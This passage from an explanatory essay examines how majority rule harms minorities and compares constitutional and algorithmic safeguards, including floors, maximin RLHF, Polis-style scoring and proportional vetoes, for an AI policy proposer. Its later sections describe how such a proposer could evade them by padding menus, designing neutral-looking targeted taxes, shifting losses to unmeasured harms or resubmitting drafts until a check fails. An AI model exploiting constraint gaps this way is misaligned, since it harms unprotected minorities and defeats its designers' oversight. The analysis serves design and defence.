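However, counting wins doesn't measure how much the losers lose. In 1994, Proposition 187 denied most public services to undocumented immigrants, yet it counts as one defeat in these figures, the same as a defeat over a bond issue. The immigrants couldn't vote, so the exit polls leave them out, and it took a court to stop the measure.

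Ballot measures on minority rights also tend to restrict those rights rather than expand them. Dyck and Lascher examined California's initiatives from 1946 to 2016 and found 15 that aimed to restrict minority rights and only one that aimed to expand civil rights. Donovan (2013), in *Direct Democracy and Campaigns Against Minorities*, argues that these campaigns focus voters on whether they like a particular group, and let a majority repeal what the group has won in courts and legislatures. A minority's representatives in a legislature can trade their votes on other bills for help, but voters deciding one question at a time have no practical way to do this.

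### Rights that courts enforce

A constitutional right forbids some policies, however many people would vote for them. If the nine citizens had an enforceable right to keep their coins, the five-way split would be unlawful whether it passed by 5 to 4 or 8 to 1. Somebody still has to decide which policies to forbid, and judges have looked for a way to do this without simply imposing their own preferences.

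In *United States v. Carolene Products* (1938), the Supreme Court upheld a federal ban on interstate shipments of milk mixed with vegetable fat and said it would generally presume that economic laws are constitutional. In the opinion's influential Footnote 4, the Court suggested less deference to some other laws, including those that restrict the political process or target religious or racial minorities. It said that prejudice against "discrete and insular minorities" might disable the politics that usually protects them.

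The legal scholar John Hart Ely built a theory on this footnote in *Democracy and Distrust* (1980). He thought judges should keep the political process open and fair, and mostly leave policy to elected officials. He compared judges to antitrust regulators, who intervene when a market has stopped working but don't otherwise set prices.

Ely's approach does little for the four citizens who lose their coins. They share no trait that anyone is prejudiced against, they can vote and campaign, and a judge would probably treat the split as an ordinary, if harsh, tax. Bruce Ackerman, another legal scholar, argued in 1985 that the footnote may favour the wrong groups. A scattered and anonymous minority, such as the poor, finds it much harder to organize than people who live close together and recognize one another.

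The political scientist Robert Dahl doubted that courts resist majorities for long. In 1957 he calculated that a new justice had joined the US Supreme Court about every 22 months, so a president could expect to appoint roughly two per term. The Court's views therefore seldom differed for long from those of the dominant national political alliance. The Court could delay a national majority, but a minority could not count on it for decades of protection. Dahl's argument applies less well to local majorities, since national judges owe their jobs to a different electorate.

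Jeremy Waldron objects in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006) that judicial review is unfair. He imagines a society with working elections and a public that cares about rights but disagrees about what they require. Letting a court settle these disagreements denies ordinary citizens an equal say without avoiding majority rule, because judges vote too. In *Callais*, six justices outvoted three.

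Waldron also points out that the people who lose a vote about rights need not be the people whose rights are at stake. Many of the citizens outvoted on a prisoners' rights law may never go to prison. So losing the vote does not by itself show that anyone has suffered tyranny. But he limits his main argument to societies where most people take minority rights seriously. Where a majority is indifferent or hostile, the case for courts is stronger, which is roughly the reasoning in footnote 4.

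### Who decides on a Swiss passport

The best evidence on legal oversight comes from Switzerland, where immigrants apply for citizenship through their municipality. In the early 1990s, about 79% of municipalities let local citizens vote on each applicant, usually by a show of hands at an assembly. Most of the others left the decision to elected politicians.

In 2003 the Federal Court banned secret ballots on applicants. Because applicants had a right to appeal, a municipality had to give reasons for a rejection, and voters in a secret ballot give none. A further ruling and new cantonal laws led about 600 municipalities to transfer the decision to their elected councils.

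Hainmueller and Hangartner (2019), in *Does Direct Democracy Hurt Immigrant Minorities?*, studied 1,360 Swiss municipalities from 1991 to 2009. They compared each municipality with itself before and after councils replaced citizens in deciding naturalization applications, allowing for nationwide trends. When citizens decided, an average of 2% of eligible foreigners became Swiss each year. The switch to councils raised this rate by 1.22 percentage points, or about 61%, and the effect grew over the next three years.

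A sudden improvement in the applicants is an unlikely explanation. Applications took three to five years to reach a vote, so people had applied before they could have known who would decide. The switch also had no visible effect on naturalizations of people married to Swiss citizens, which federal officials handle.

People from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia gained most from the switch to council decisions, while southern Europeans gained little or nothing. The switch made a large difference where the anti-immigration Swiss People's Party was strong and almost none where it was weak. Hainmueller and Hangartner argue that if councillors were just more tolerant than voters, all immigrants should have gained by about the same amount everywhere. Councils also naturalized more people after years with many successful appeals, but municipalities where citizens still voted did not.

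These patterns are consistent with councillors expecting a judge to read their reasons. Under the old system, voters had mostly ignored the legal criteria. In *Who Gets a Swiss Passport?* (2013), the same two researchers found that an applicant's country of origin affected the outcome more than any other characteristic. Language skills, a lawful reason for rejection, had almost no effect.

The result is encouraging because the councils also decided by majority and faced the same electorate. Immigrants without a vote did much better even though the quota stayed the same and the public may have been just as hostile. The study can't fully separate the effect of court review from other differences between councillors and voters, but the results by origin and place are convincing evidence that review contributed.

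The same effect would be harder to get for a budget. Under Swiss law, a municipality may reject an applicant for poor language skills but not for being Turkish, so a judge can check the stated reason against a list. A council that took four citizens' coins could say it needed the revenue, and few constitutions give a judge grounds to call that unlawful. As Kagan argued in *Callais*, a legislature can nearly always find an acceptable reason.

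### What a vote is worth

Voting rights are especially important in Ely's approach because politicians who won under the existing rules have little reason to let new people vote. The Voting Rights Act allowed economists to measure how much money those rights are worth.

*Valuing the Vote* (Cascio and Washington, 2012) compares Southern states that had literacy tests in 1965 with those that did not. The Voting Rights Act abolished the tests that year. Between 1964 and 1968, Black registration rose from about 34% to 57% in the states that had tests and from 60% to 71% in the states that did not.

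The study tested whether state money shifted towards counties with larger Black populations after the Voting Rights Act of 1965, and whether the shift was bigger in states that had lost a literacy test. The shift was bigger in those states. For every ten percentage points of Black population, a county there gained about 5% more state money per person over the next decade and a half. The average county gained 12.4%. Nearly three-quarters of state transfers paid for education, and before the Act transfers had supplied almost 40% of local government revenue.

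Black voters were still a minority of the electorate. The South had no Black governors in this period and very few Black state legislators, so white politicians must have made most of these decisions. George Wallace, who had promised "segregation forever" as governor of Alabama in 1963, courted Black voters in the 1970s. Lindbeck and Weibull's model would predict this, since a politician seeking votes gains nothing by spending money on people who can't vote.

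The money went to county governments, which could have spent it on white residents. Cascio and Washington found that school enrolment among Black teenagers also rose in the counties that gained, which suggests that at least some of the money reached Black families. The result also shows how much the size of the electorate matters, since a national majority passed the Act over the opposition of local majorities, as Madison might have hoped.

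### Higher quotas

Raising the quota seems the most direct way to protect people from a bare majority because a proposer then needs more votes, though still not everyone's. In the nine-citizen example, q people who take everything get 90/q coins each. They prefer this to the common project, which gives everyone 12 coins, whenever q is 7 or less.

| Quota | Each winner gets | Citizens left with nothing | Beats the common project? | Beats the fallback of 10 coins each? |
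|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18 | 4 | yes | yes |
| 6 | 15 | 3 | yes | yes |
| 7 | 12.9 | 2 | yes | yes |
| 8 | 11.25 | 1 | no | yes |
| 9 | 10 | 0 | no | no |

Quotas of six and seven, about two-thirds and three-quarters of the voters, reduce the number of victims but leave the remaining victims no better off. A quota of eight protects the ninth citizen, but only if somebody puts the common project on the ballot. If the alternative is the fallback, eight people can still take his 10 coins.

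A quota of eight protects the minority here because the project is so productive. The split loses when the quota, as a share of all voters, is larger than the split's total divided by the alternative's total, which here is 90/108, or 83%. A two-thirds quota would be enough only if the project increased the total by more than half. If the proposer could build the project and also decide who gets all 108 coins, even a quota of eight would fail, because eight people would get 13.5 each and the ninth nothing.

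Only unanimity guarantees everyone at least the fallback. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock explained why groups might still choose a lower quota. They show that external costs, which a person expects to suffer from decisions that others make against his wishes, are lowest when everyone must agree (chapter *The Rule of Unanimity*). But the time and effort of reaching agreement grow with the quota (next chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*). Under unanimity these decision-making costs can be very high, because any member can hold out for a bigger share. The best quota minimizes the sum of the two costs.

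Suppose a citizen doesn't know whether he will be on the winning side. With a quota of q votes, he has a (9 − q)/9 chance of losing his 10 coins. Suppose also that bargaining costs each citizen half a coin when the quota is five, and that this cost doubles with each additional vote required.

| Quota | Expected loss from exclusion | Bargaining cost | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.4 | 0.5 | 4.9 |
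| 6 | 3.3 | 1 | 4.3 |
| 7 | 2.2 | 2 | 4.2 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 4 | 5.1 |
| 9 | 0 | 8 | 8.0 |

With these invented numbers, a quota of seven is best, although it still lets seven people take everything from the other two. Buchanan and Tullock's citizen accepts that risk because he doesn't know which group he will be in. Someone who already knows he will be one of the two would choose a quota of nine.

The political scientist Douglas Rae objected that the calculation treats an unwanted policy as worse than the absence of a needed one. If both are equally bad, he argued, majority rule is best, because it gives a person the lowest chance of a decision going against them.

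### When the fallback is the injustice

McGann (2004), in *The Tyranny of the Supermajority*, goes further and argues that majority rule protects the worst-off minority better than any higher quota does. Raising the quota makes it harder to assemble a winning group, so it can add to the outcomes that a person could not overturn by joining with others, but it can never remove any. The worst outcome he could be stuck with therefore gets worse or stays the same.

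Suppose the five-way split has already happened and is now the fallback. Five citizens have 18 coins each, the other four have none, and there is no common project. The four can get some coins by offering 19 each to some of the five for their votes and sharing the rest.

| Quota | Votes the four must buy | Coins left for each of the four |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 17.75 |
| 6 | 2 | 13 |
| 7 | 3 | 8.25 |
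| 8 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 5 | no deal possible |

Under majority rule, people left with nothing need only one defector to end up nearly as rich as the five had been, while under unanimity they stay at zero permanently. A high quota therefore protects people who have something to lose but prevents those who have already lost it from recovering, and the same people may be in both positions at different times.

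American history gives some support to McGann's argument. For decades, Southern senators fought civil rights bills with the filibuster, which lets a minority of the Senate block a bill by refusing to end debate. The Voting Rights Act passed only after the Senate voted 70 to 30 to end a filibuster against it. Hajnal and Louch warn in *Are There Winners and Losers* that requiring a supermajority for initiatives in California could backfire on minorities who want to pass their own measures.

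But the escape McGann describes depends on the excluded four finding a defector. If the five in the majority vote as a bloc, the four have nobody to win over, whereas a quota of six would at least have stopped the five from passing the original split alone. The four must also be able to make a counteroffer, which is impossible when one proposer controls the agenda. Even if they succeed, four of the original winners are left with nothing.

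A high quota keeps current law in place unless a large majority votes to change it. It therefore suits people who are reasonably secure under current law and face a permanent, hostile majority, but works badly for people whose main complaint is about current law.

### Group vetoes and power-sharing

A group veto, unlike a higher quota, specifies whose extra votes the proposer needs. Its best-known American advocate was John C. Calhoun, a senator from South Carolina and vice president. In *Discourse On The Constitution and Government*, he distinguished the numerical majority, which counts individuals, from the concurrent majority, in which each major interest in society must consent separately and so has a "negative", or veto.

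Calhoun expected vetoes to produce harmony because each interest, unable to act without the others, would have to offer terms they could accept. He cited juries, which manage to reach unanimous verdicts. In Kim and Lim's experiments, people bargaining over losses did usually agree quickly under unanimity, but the language-model agents in Fuad Ali's study mostly ended up with the fallback.

Calhoun meant to protect the slaveholding South, which was a minority in the nation. Enslaved people made up more than half the population of South Carolina, but they had no say in whether the state gave its consent. His system would have let slaveholders veto any national attempt to free the much larger group of people they held by force.

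This was a monstrous use of the idea, but it shows a general weakness: a group veto protects each group as a whole from the other, but doesn't protect its members from a majority within their own group. Suppose the nine citizens belong to a group of five and a group of four, and a policy needs a majority within each. The five can no longer take everything from the four. But three people from each group can form a coalition of six, take all 90 coins and get 15 each, which they prefer to the common project. Two members of the larger group and one member of the smaller group then get nothing.

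Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt, in *When Should the Majority Rule?*, argue against treating all restraints on majorities alike. Some protect individual rights, while others protect minorities that already have a lot of power. Giving powerful minorities special terms may have helped some countries become democracies by winning the agreement of people who could have stopped the change. But they think the healthiest democracies today keep a small, strong set of protections and otherwise let majorities govern.

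The political scientist Arend Lijphart developed a more humane version of group consent in *Democracy in Plural Societies* (1977). He wanted to know why some deeply divided countries, such as the Netherlands, had remained stable democracies. He identified four features of what he called consociational democracy: leaders of all the main groups govern together, each group can veto decisions on its vital interests, groups receive public jobs and money in proportion to their size, and each group runs its own affairs in areas such as schooling.

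Apart from the veto, these features work by giving the minority a part in writing policy or by removing the question from the common vote. If Protestants and Catholics run their own schools, neither can outvote the other on the syllabus. Such separate control could help with language, religion and education, but would help less with a tax rate or a flight path.

It is hard to tell how much of the peace in Lijphart's countries came from power-sharing. Leaders who agree to share power may already have been willing to compromise, which would make power-sharing look more effective than it is. Other countries adopt it after a civil war, which would make it look less effective. No study of power-sharing has a comparison as clean as the Swiss one.

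Power-sharing also needs an official list of groups. Bosnia's constitution, part of the 1995 agreement that ended its war, reserves the three seats of the presidency for a Bosniak, a Croat and a Serb. Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, could not stand for any of them. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that excluding them was discrimination.

In Northern Ireland, the 1998 peace agreement let 30 members of the Assembly require a measure to win enough support among both unionists and nationalists, so that neither community could dominate the other. In November 2015 the Assembly voted 53 to 52 to support same-sex marriage, but unionists used this rule to block the motion. Gay couples in both communities had to wait until 2019, when the UK Parliament, elected by a much larger and more varied public, voted to make same-sex marriage legal.

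## Which constraints would stop an AI proposer from sacrificing a minority?

Constitutional protections rely on judges, voters or group leaders to stop a harmful policy. Designers of an AI proposer can also write the protection as a formula and apply it to every draft. Several such formulas have serious support, and most rule out the five-way split, at least in their simplest versions. They differ in what the system will propose instead and how it could get around them.

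### A floor under everyone

The most direct constraint forbids any policy that leaves somebody below the fallback:

payoff ≥ fallback, for every person

The payoff includes any compensation. The five-way split leaves four people with 0 coins instead of 10, so it fails. Compensation can't fix this, because the five gain only the 40 coins that the four lose, and paying the four back returns everyone to 10.

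Requiring compensation still allows policies that create more than they destroy. For example, a reservoir might flood one citizen's land and wipe out his 10 coins, but raise the other eight citizens to 13 coins each. If each of them pays him 1.25 coins, he is back at 10 and they still have 11.75 each. He can't hold out for more, as he could under a unanimity rule, because the compensation rule depends on the size of his loss, not his consent.

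A floor doesn't stop the proposer from building a bare majority. It still permits the skewed version of the common project, in which five citizens share the whole gain and the other four stay at 10 coins. That version beats an equal division by 5 votes to 4.

In Ali's bargaining games, all 15 deals that passed under majority rule left one group below its fallback, so a floor at that level would have blocked them all. The floor alone would not have led the proposers to the plan that suited everyone.

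Somebody also has to measure the loss. American law has a floor of this kind for property, because the Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes it. In *United States v. Causby* (1946), the Supreme Court applied this rule to a chicken farmer whose birds died in panic as military planes flew low over his land. But it limited the right to flights so low and frequent that they directly interfere with the use of the land, so a householder who only sleeps badly under a new flight path usually has no claim.

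The more serious problem is that a floor, like a high quota, protects whatever people already have, however they got it. If the split has already happened, the floor forbids the project from giving everyone 12 coins, because the five who now hold 18 would lose 6 each. The other four could get at most the project's whole gain of 18 coins, or 4.5 each. By slave owners' accounting, Britain applied a floor when it abolished slavery in most of its empire in 1833. It set aside £20 million to compensate them and paid the people they had enslaved nothing.

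One repair is to protect each person only up to a stated level, L:

payoff ≥ the smaller of his fallback and L

If L is 10 coins, the five-way split is still forbidden when everyone starts with 10. After the split, however, the project is allowed, because the five may fall from 18 to 12. The difficulty is then choosing L. If a majority can set L at 4, the proposer can take 6 coins from each of four people who started with 10.

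### Objectives that weigh the worst off

Designers can change what the system maximizes instead of forbidding certain outcomes. A maximin objective scores a policy by the payoff of the person who does worst. The Nash product multiplies everyone's payoffs together, so it is zero if anyone gets nothing. For a group of nine, taking the ninth root of the product puts it on the same scale as an average.

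| Policy | Average coins | Lowest payoff | Ninth root of the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Five-way split | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Common project | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Four get 30 each, five get 9 each | 18.3 | 9 | 15.4 |

Neither objective selects the split, but they rank the last row differently. The last row has a higher Nash product than the project, even though it leaves five people below the fallback. Maximin ranks the project higher, and would still do so if the policy in the last row gave eight people 100 coins each and the ninth 11.9.

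The mathematician John Nash's original bargaining solution multiplies gains over the fallback instead of total payoffs, and considers only policies that leave nobody worse off than the fallback. *S2T-RLHF* (2026), a paper on training language models, describes the fallback as a disagreement point, which is what each party receives without an agreement. This version rules out the last row of the table, but it has the same weakness as the floor. If five citizens start with 18 coins each and four start with none, it divides the project's gain equally and leaves the four with 2 coins each. Maximin and the plain product would both give everyone 12.

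Small engineering choices can weaken the protection. *TriAlign* (2026) trains a language model on a Nash product over social groups, because maximizing the average might favour majorities. To keep the calculation stable, it adds a small constant to each group's reward before multiplying, so a group that gets nothing no longer makes the product zero. In the nine-citizen example, no gain to the other eight would make leaving one person with nothing score higher than the project under the true product. If a constant of 0.01 were added, that option would score higher once the eight got a little over 29 coins each.

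*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known use of maximin in language models. Its method starts with a guess at the number of rater groups. It assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices, refits the models, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Then, at each step of training the language model, it finds the group with the lowest reward and adjusts the language model to raise that reward.

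Chakraborty and colleagues trained a single reward model on the choices of two groups of simulated users. When the groups supplied equal amounts of data, the model predicted the second group's choices correctly 70% of the time. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, accuracy for the second group fell to 42%, while accuracy for the first rose from 67% to 72%. A language model trained on the ten-to-one data beat its untrained version only 45% of the time by the minority's standards. The maximin model did so 60% of the time, and also did slightly better by the majority's standards.

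That comparison overstates the benefit of maximin, which seems to have been trained on groups of equal size. An ordinary model trained on equal groups won 52% of the time by the second group's standards, so a fairer estimate of the benefit is about eight percentage points. The test used only 50 prompts, so this is a difference of about four answers, and GPT-4 both simulated the raters and judged the answers.

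Maximin does worst when the neglected group is small, because it learns each group's preferences only from that group's data and can't reliably raise a group's reward if it models those preferences poorly. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated one of the experiments with different proportions and found that the minority had to supply about 20% of the data before it came close to parity.

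Their own method uses everyone's data to learn the preferences that groups share, then estimates how much weight each group gives them. In one test, a small model answered school maths problems. The majority wanted short answers and the minority wanted detailed, step-by-step ones, though both cared somewhat about correct answers. The table gives the minority's average score, which was about 0.42 when the system knew the minority's preferences exactly.

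| Minority's share of the data | Maximin | Shared representation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.30 | 0.27 |

The new method did better than maximin when the minority supplied 10% of the data or less, and worse at 15% and 20%. In a test with film reviews, it did better at every proportion. The same problem affects the group guarantees of Brodkey and colleagues. The amount of data these guarantees require grows only slowly with the number of groups, but doubles each time the smallest group's share halves.

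It is also hard to say which group is worst off. Comparisons between answers reveal only differences between a group's scores, so designers must choose each group's zero, and that choice can determine which group maximin helps. Subtracting each group's score for the fallback settles where zero lies. The Nash product of the resulting gains also ranks answers in a way that is unaffected by each group's scale, because doubling one group's scale doubles every product.

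All these methods weigh groups rather than individuals, so a system could take every coin from one member of each group, share the coins among the other members within each group, and leave both groups' averages unchanged. Much of this work is also new. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that some of the links between social choice theory and methods such as MaxMin-RLHF are not yet settled practice.

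### Approval from every opinion group

Some online platforms look for statements that opposing groups both support. Polis, an open-source tool that Taiwan's government used in its 2015 consultation on Uber, lets people submit short statements and vote on one another's. Software sorts the participants into a few groups according to how they voted, then scores each statement by multiplying together one number from each group:

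(agree votes + 1)/(all votes + 2)

This is roughly the share of the group that agrees. The added 1 and 2 keep one or two early votes from producing a score of exactly 0 or 1. Because Polis multiplies the groups' shares, overwhelming support in a large group can't make up for rejection by a small one.

The nine citizens might form two opinion groups, one of five and one of four. The table compares the split and the project with a policy that takes 8 coins from one member of the smaller group and gives one coin to each of the other eight citizens.

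| Policy | Yes votes, group of five | Yes votes, group of four | Total | Polis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-way split | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.14 |
| Take 8 coins from one person | 5 | 3 | 8 | 0.57 |
| Common project | 5 | 4 | 9 | 0.71 |

The split scores low only because the opinion groups match the line between winners and losers. If the four losers were divided equally between the groups, the split's score would double to 0.29. The score does little to protect the person who loses 8 coins, since most of his group votes yes. In a group of thousands, his vote would barely affect the score.

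X, formerly Twitter, uses a related method for Community Notes, which are users' corrections to misleading posts. Other users rate each note's helpfulness, and the software fits a model to all the ratings:

predicted rating = average + rater's generosity + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The algorithm infers viewpoints from patterns in the ratings, without asking anyone about politics. Penalties in the fitting process favor explaining ratings by viewpoint where possible. The original version showed a note publicly only if its quality score reached 0.4.

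We can apply this to policies by giving the five citizens a viewpoint of +1 and the four a viewpoint of −1, and counting a yes vote as 1 and a no vote as 0. Without the penalties and the first two terms, the model fits the split's votes exactly when the split has a quality of 0.5 and a viewpoint of 0.5. The project gets a quality of 1. Adding a hundred people who think like the five would leave the split's quality at 0.5, so a majority can't raise the score by growing.

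These systems work well for their intended purpose. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that this approach to notes reduces the spread of misinformation, but points out that such methods lack formal guarantees. The systems are also used to evaluate text, and people may agree to a statement more readily than to a policy such as a tax.

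The main weakness of rewarding agreement across the biggest existing divide, as a protection for minorities, is that the people who lose from a policy may be spread across both sides. For example, householders under a flight path vote for every party, so left and right could agree to send the planes over their homes. Rewarding a proposer for cross-party support would therefore encourage it to look for policies that harm people whom neither side counts as its own.

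### The same rule for everyone

James Buchanan, whose work with Tullock favoured higher quotas, later looked for a constraint that would work under simple majority rule. In *Politics by Principle, Not Interest* (1998), he and Roger Congleton argued that a majority should be free to choose any policy as long as it applies to everyone in the same way. In its strictest form, the rule is

payoff − fallback = the same amount for every person

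If the proposer can only raise or lower everyone's coins together, it can't propose the split or the skewed version of the project. The majority then can't gain at the minority's expense, so it will build the project, which is the only way left to make its own members better off.

Real policies affect people differently, so Buchanan and Congleton favoured a looser test that applies the same formula to everyone. A flat tax that funds an equal grant to each person would pass. If five citizens have 18 coins each and four have none, a 50% tax leaves the five with 14 each and the four with 5 each. Uniform treatment permits this tax but the floor forbids it, though the five would probably vote it down anyway.

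A proposer can easily evade the looser test. If four of the nine citizens own fishing boats, it can propose a tax of 10 coins per boat and divide the revenue equally among all nine. This plan applies the same formula to everyone, but it leaves each boat owner with 4.4 coins and each of the other five with 14.4. The plan would beat both the fallback and the project by 5 votes to 4.

Such a tax is easy to find if it doesn't matter which five people win. A yes-or-no trait that each citizen has with even odds, independently of the others, has a 49% chance of dividing nine people exactly five to four. A system with a few hundred facts about each citizen would have a choice of neutral-looking taxes for nearly any majority.

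Legislatures have long written laws that target a place or group without naming it. Many American states restrict laws that single out one place, so lawmakers describe the place instead. New York's statutes often refer to cities with a population of one million or more, and the state has only one. Literacy tests and poll taxes were also uniform on paper, but they were used to keep Black citizens from voting.

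A rule requiring uniform treatment can do harm even when nobody evades it. It would forbid flood relief for the only valley that flooded, unless it allowed a formula based on need. It would permit a law making one group's language official, because such a law formally treats everyone alike. If a majority votes as a bloc, a strict uniformity rule would also prevent the outvoted minority from splitting that majority by offering some of its members a better deal.

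### A veto in proportion to numbers

The economist Hervé Moulin proposed in 1981 that a group's power to reject outcomes should match its size. A group can block a policy if all its members prefer a large enough share of the alternatives to it:

share of alternatives they all prefer > 1 − (group's share of the voters)

In an example from Chooi and colleagues, a group with 30% of the voters can stop a proposal if its members agree that 70% of the alternatives are better. The proportional veto core is the set of policies that no group can block. It gives the right answer for the nine citizens when the menu is the split, the project and the fallback. The four losers make up 44% of the voters, so they can block the split if they all prefer more than 56% of the menu to it. They do, because they all prefer the project and the fallback, which are 67% of the menu. All nine citizens together can block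 the fallback because they all prefer the project, which leaves only the project in the core.

The answer changes if somebody changes the menu.

| Menu | What survives |
|---|---|
| One split, the project, the fallback | The project |
| Two near-identical splits, the project, the fallback | Both splits |
| All 126 five-way splits, the project, the fallback | Every split and the project |

Adding a trivial variation of the split to the menu reverses the result. The four now prefer only half of the menu to either version of the split, which isn't enough to block it. The five now prefer half of the menu to the project, and they need only 44%, so they can block the project. With all 126 splits on the menu, the veto has very little effect because the losers from any one split disagree about most of the others.

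An AI proposer that writes the list of alternatives could therefore pad it. Chooi and colleagues accept that the veto depends on how the alternatives are generated, and argue that this can be an advantage. If a language model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority, the minority should be able to block the insult because it is so unusual. The Schulze voting rule, which the Habermas Machine uses, ignores duplicates, so if voters saw the 99 neutral statements as interchangeable, a slight majority for the insult would make it the winner. But the veto works only if the source of the alternatives is itself broadly acceptable. In Chooi and colleagues' experiments, a language model wrote each statement from the perspective of a randomly chosen voter, which would be much harder for a proposer to rig.

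Their procedure for finding a policy in the core collects a large sample of alternatives, then repeatedly picks a voter at random to strike out the one he likes least, until one remains. The number of steps doesn't depend on the size of the population, but halving the permitted error roughly quadruples it. In tests with simulated voters, the method reliably found statements close to the core, whereas the Schulze rule and plurality voting sometimes chose ones that a sizeable group had strong grounds to reject. Language models that wrote a consensus statement directly also did well, unless they were poorly matched to the population.

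Voters can also manipulate the outcome. *Computing the proportional veto core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020) showed that a computer can quickly work out how a voter who fears the worst should misreport his preferences. *Policy Aggregation* (2024) extends the veto to choosing one AI policy for many people, where computers might routinely do such calculations.

### An equal share of the budget

A government choosing many projects can give people proportional power to fund projects as well as to reject them. In participatory budgeting, residents vote on how to spend part of a public budget. The usual "greedy" method funds the most popular project that fits the budget, then the next most popular that fits what is left, and so on. The method of equal shares instead gives each voter an equal part of the budget. It funds a project only if the project's supporters can cover the cost from their shares,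 starting with whichever project costs its supporters least per head.

Suppose the nine citizens have a public budget of 90 coins and every project costs 18. Five citizens want one set of five projects, and the other four want a different set.

| Method | Projects for the five | Projects for the four |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5 | 0 |
| Equal shares | 2 | 2 |
| Equal shares, with greedy spending the remainder | 3 | 2 |

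Under equal shares, the five control 50 coins and the four control 40, so each side can pay for two projects. That leaves 18 coins between them, but neither side has enough left to pay for another project alone.

In *Fair Compromises in Participatory Budgeting*, Adams, Majumdar and Pournaras (2025) applied both methods to votes from two real elections. Aarau, Switzerland, used equal shares in 2023, with 1,703 voters, 33 projects and a budget of 50,000 francs. Toulouse, France, used the greedy method in 2019, with 1,494 voters, 30 projects and a budget of €1 million.

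On the actual votes, equal shares reduced inequality less than the example suggests. Inequality was almost the same under both methods when Adams and colleagues measured satisfaction by the fraction of winning projects a person had voted for. But when they weighted projects by cost, equal shares was clearly more equal, especially in Toulouse. Equal shares also lowered average satisfaction. In Aarau, the average voter had supported 17% of the winning projects under equal shares and 28% under the greedy method. In both cities, under both methods, at least one voter had supported no winning project. Equal shares protects groups that agree on something, but a person with unusual tastes may have nobody to pool his share with.

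Adams and colleagues then replaced each resident with a simulated voter and used reinforcement learning to teach it which projects to support. A voter earned a reward when a project it had voted for won and matched its interests. After 400 rounds, the voters had moved towards cheaper projects. The worst-off voter now got at least one project it had voted for in three of the four cases, but not under the greedy method in Aarau.

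Part of this improvement may come from how satisfaction was measured, since the simulated voters could raise theirs by voting for likely winners, even if they would have liked other projects better. The researchers also had to guess people's interests from their original votes. The experiment trained the voters, while an AI proposer would choose the projects. If none of the projects on the list appealed to the four citizens, their 40 coins would be useless to them.

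Equal shares also doesn't let people vote against anything, so five citizens could use their own shares to fund a rubbish dump beside the homes of the other four.

### Training constraints and checks on finished proposals

Designers can apply most of these formulas during training or to finished proposals. The simplest training version subtracts a penalty from the reward:

reward = 1 if the proposal wins − λ × total coins that people lose below the fallback

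λ is the penalty for each coin taken. Suppose the alternative is the common project, the system can only move the existing 90 coins, and citizens vote strictly for whatever gives them more. To win, the system must offer five citizens slightly more than 12 coins each, which means taking about 10 coins in total from the other four, and it will do this whenever λ is below 0.1. The penalty reduces the theft from 40 coins to 10, but the system will still take those 10 if winning is worth more than the penalty, whereas a true floor acts like an infinite λ.

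Gopinadh and colleagues argue for acting at this stage, because later corrections address only the effects of an objective that neglects minorities. A system that has learned to look for harmless policies will also produce better drafts. But Halpern and colleagues point out that even a reward model with desirable properties can produce a language model without them, because strong optimization magnifies small errors in the reward model's scores.

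A check on finished proposals can use different data and people who had no part in building the system. It can also apply to every proposer by limiting what may go on the ballot. Without such a rule, a system trained with a perfect floor would offer the common project and lose 5 to 4 to an unconstrained rival that offered the split.

Repeated attempts make a check less reliable. If a check misses 1% of harmful drafts, and its mistakes are independent, a system that submits 500 harmful drafts has a 99% chance of getting at least one through. Limiting the number of attempts helps, as does keeping the result of the final check out of the training data.

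The stopping rule also matters. *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (Briman, Shapiro and Talmon, 2025) describes an AI mediator that writes compromise texts and merges groups of supporters around them. Its designers can set it to stop at a majority, a larger quota or full consensus, and the paper's simulations stopped at a simple majority. A mediator that stops there does not go on to look for wording that the remaining people could accept.

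### Why an optimizer finds what a constraint leaves out

Suppose each of the nine citizens has 10 coins and 10 free hours, and the designers impose a floor on coins alone. The system could propose that four citizens keep their coins but each do eight hours of unpaid work, with every hour producing one coin to be split equally among the other five. The four would still have 10 coins each, so the proposal meets the floor. The other five would each have 16.4 coins and would prefer this to the project.

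Without the floor, the system could have won by taking either coins or hours. The floor removes every winning proposal that takes coins and leaves those that take hours. A reward for winning gives the system no reason to avoid these, since it doesn't need the four's votes. The constraint therefore moves the harm from coins to hours, which nobody is measuring. A human official drafting three versions of a policy might find such a gap by accident, but a system that compares millions of versions by their score will keep whichever ones exploit it.

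The same thing can happen with each of the other constraints. A system can shift losses onto individuals within a group, people spread across both opinion groups, people who share a neutral-sounding trait, or residents whose preferred projects never make the list. This can happen without any hostility towards the victims, and the system's designers may not notice. Adding more measurements reduces the problem, but wellbeing, safety and dignity are hard to count, and people who are not yet born or can't vote may be missing from the data.

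AI developers' written rules for their models are less precise. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to act, where feasible, in ways that a very wide range of people could reasonably accept, and to take seriously those who would object. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec list persecution among the severe harms that the company's models should never facilitate. Because this guidance is broad, a model following it could object to the eight hours of unpaid work even though no formula mentions hours. But the model must judge what is reasonable, and outsiders can't check that judgement as easily as they can check a sum of coins. A ban on persecution also probably wouldn't cover an ordinary budget that leaves 49% of people worse off.

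### When a minority blocks what most people want

One objection is that these rules let a few people block what nearly everyone reasonably wants. Cities need airports and sewage works, and almost any reform makes somebody worse off. A minority may also be defending a privilege.

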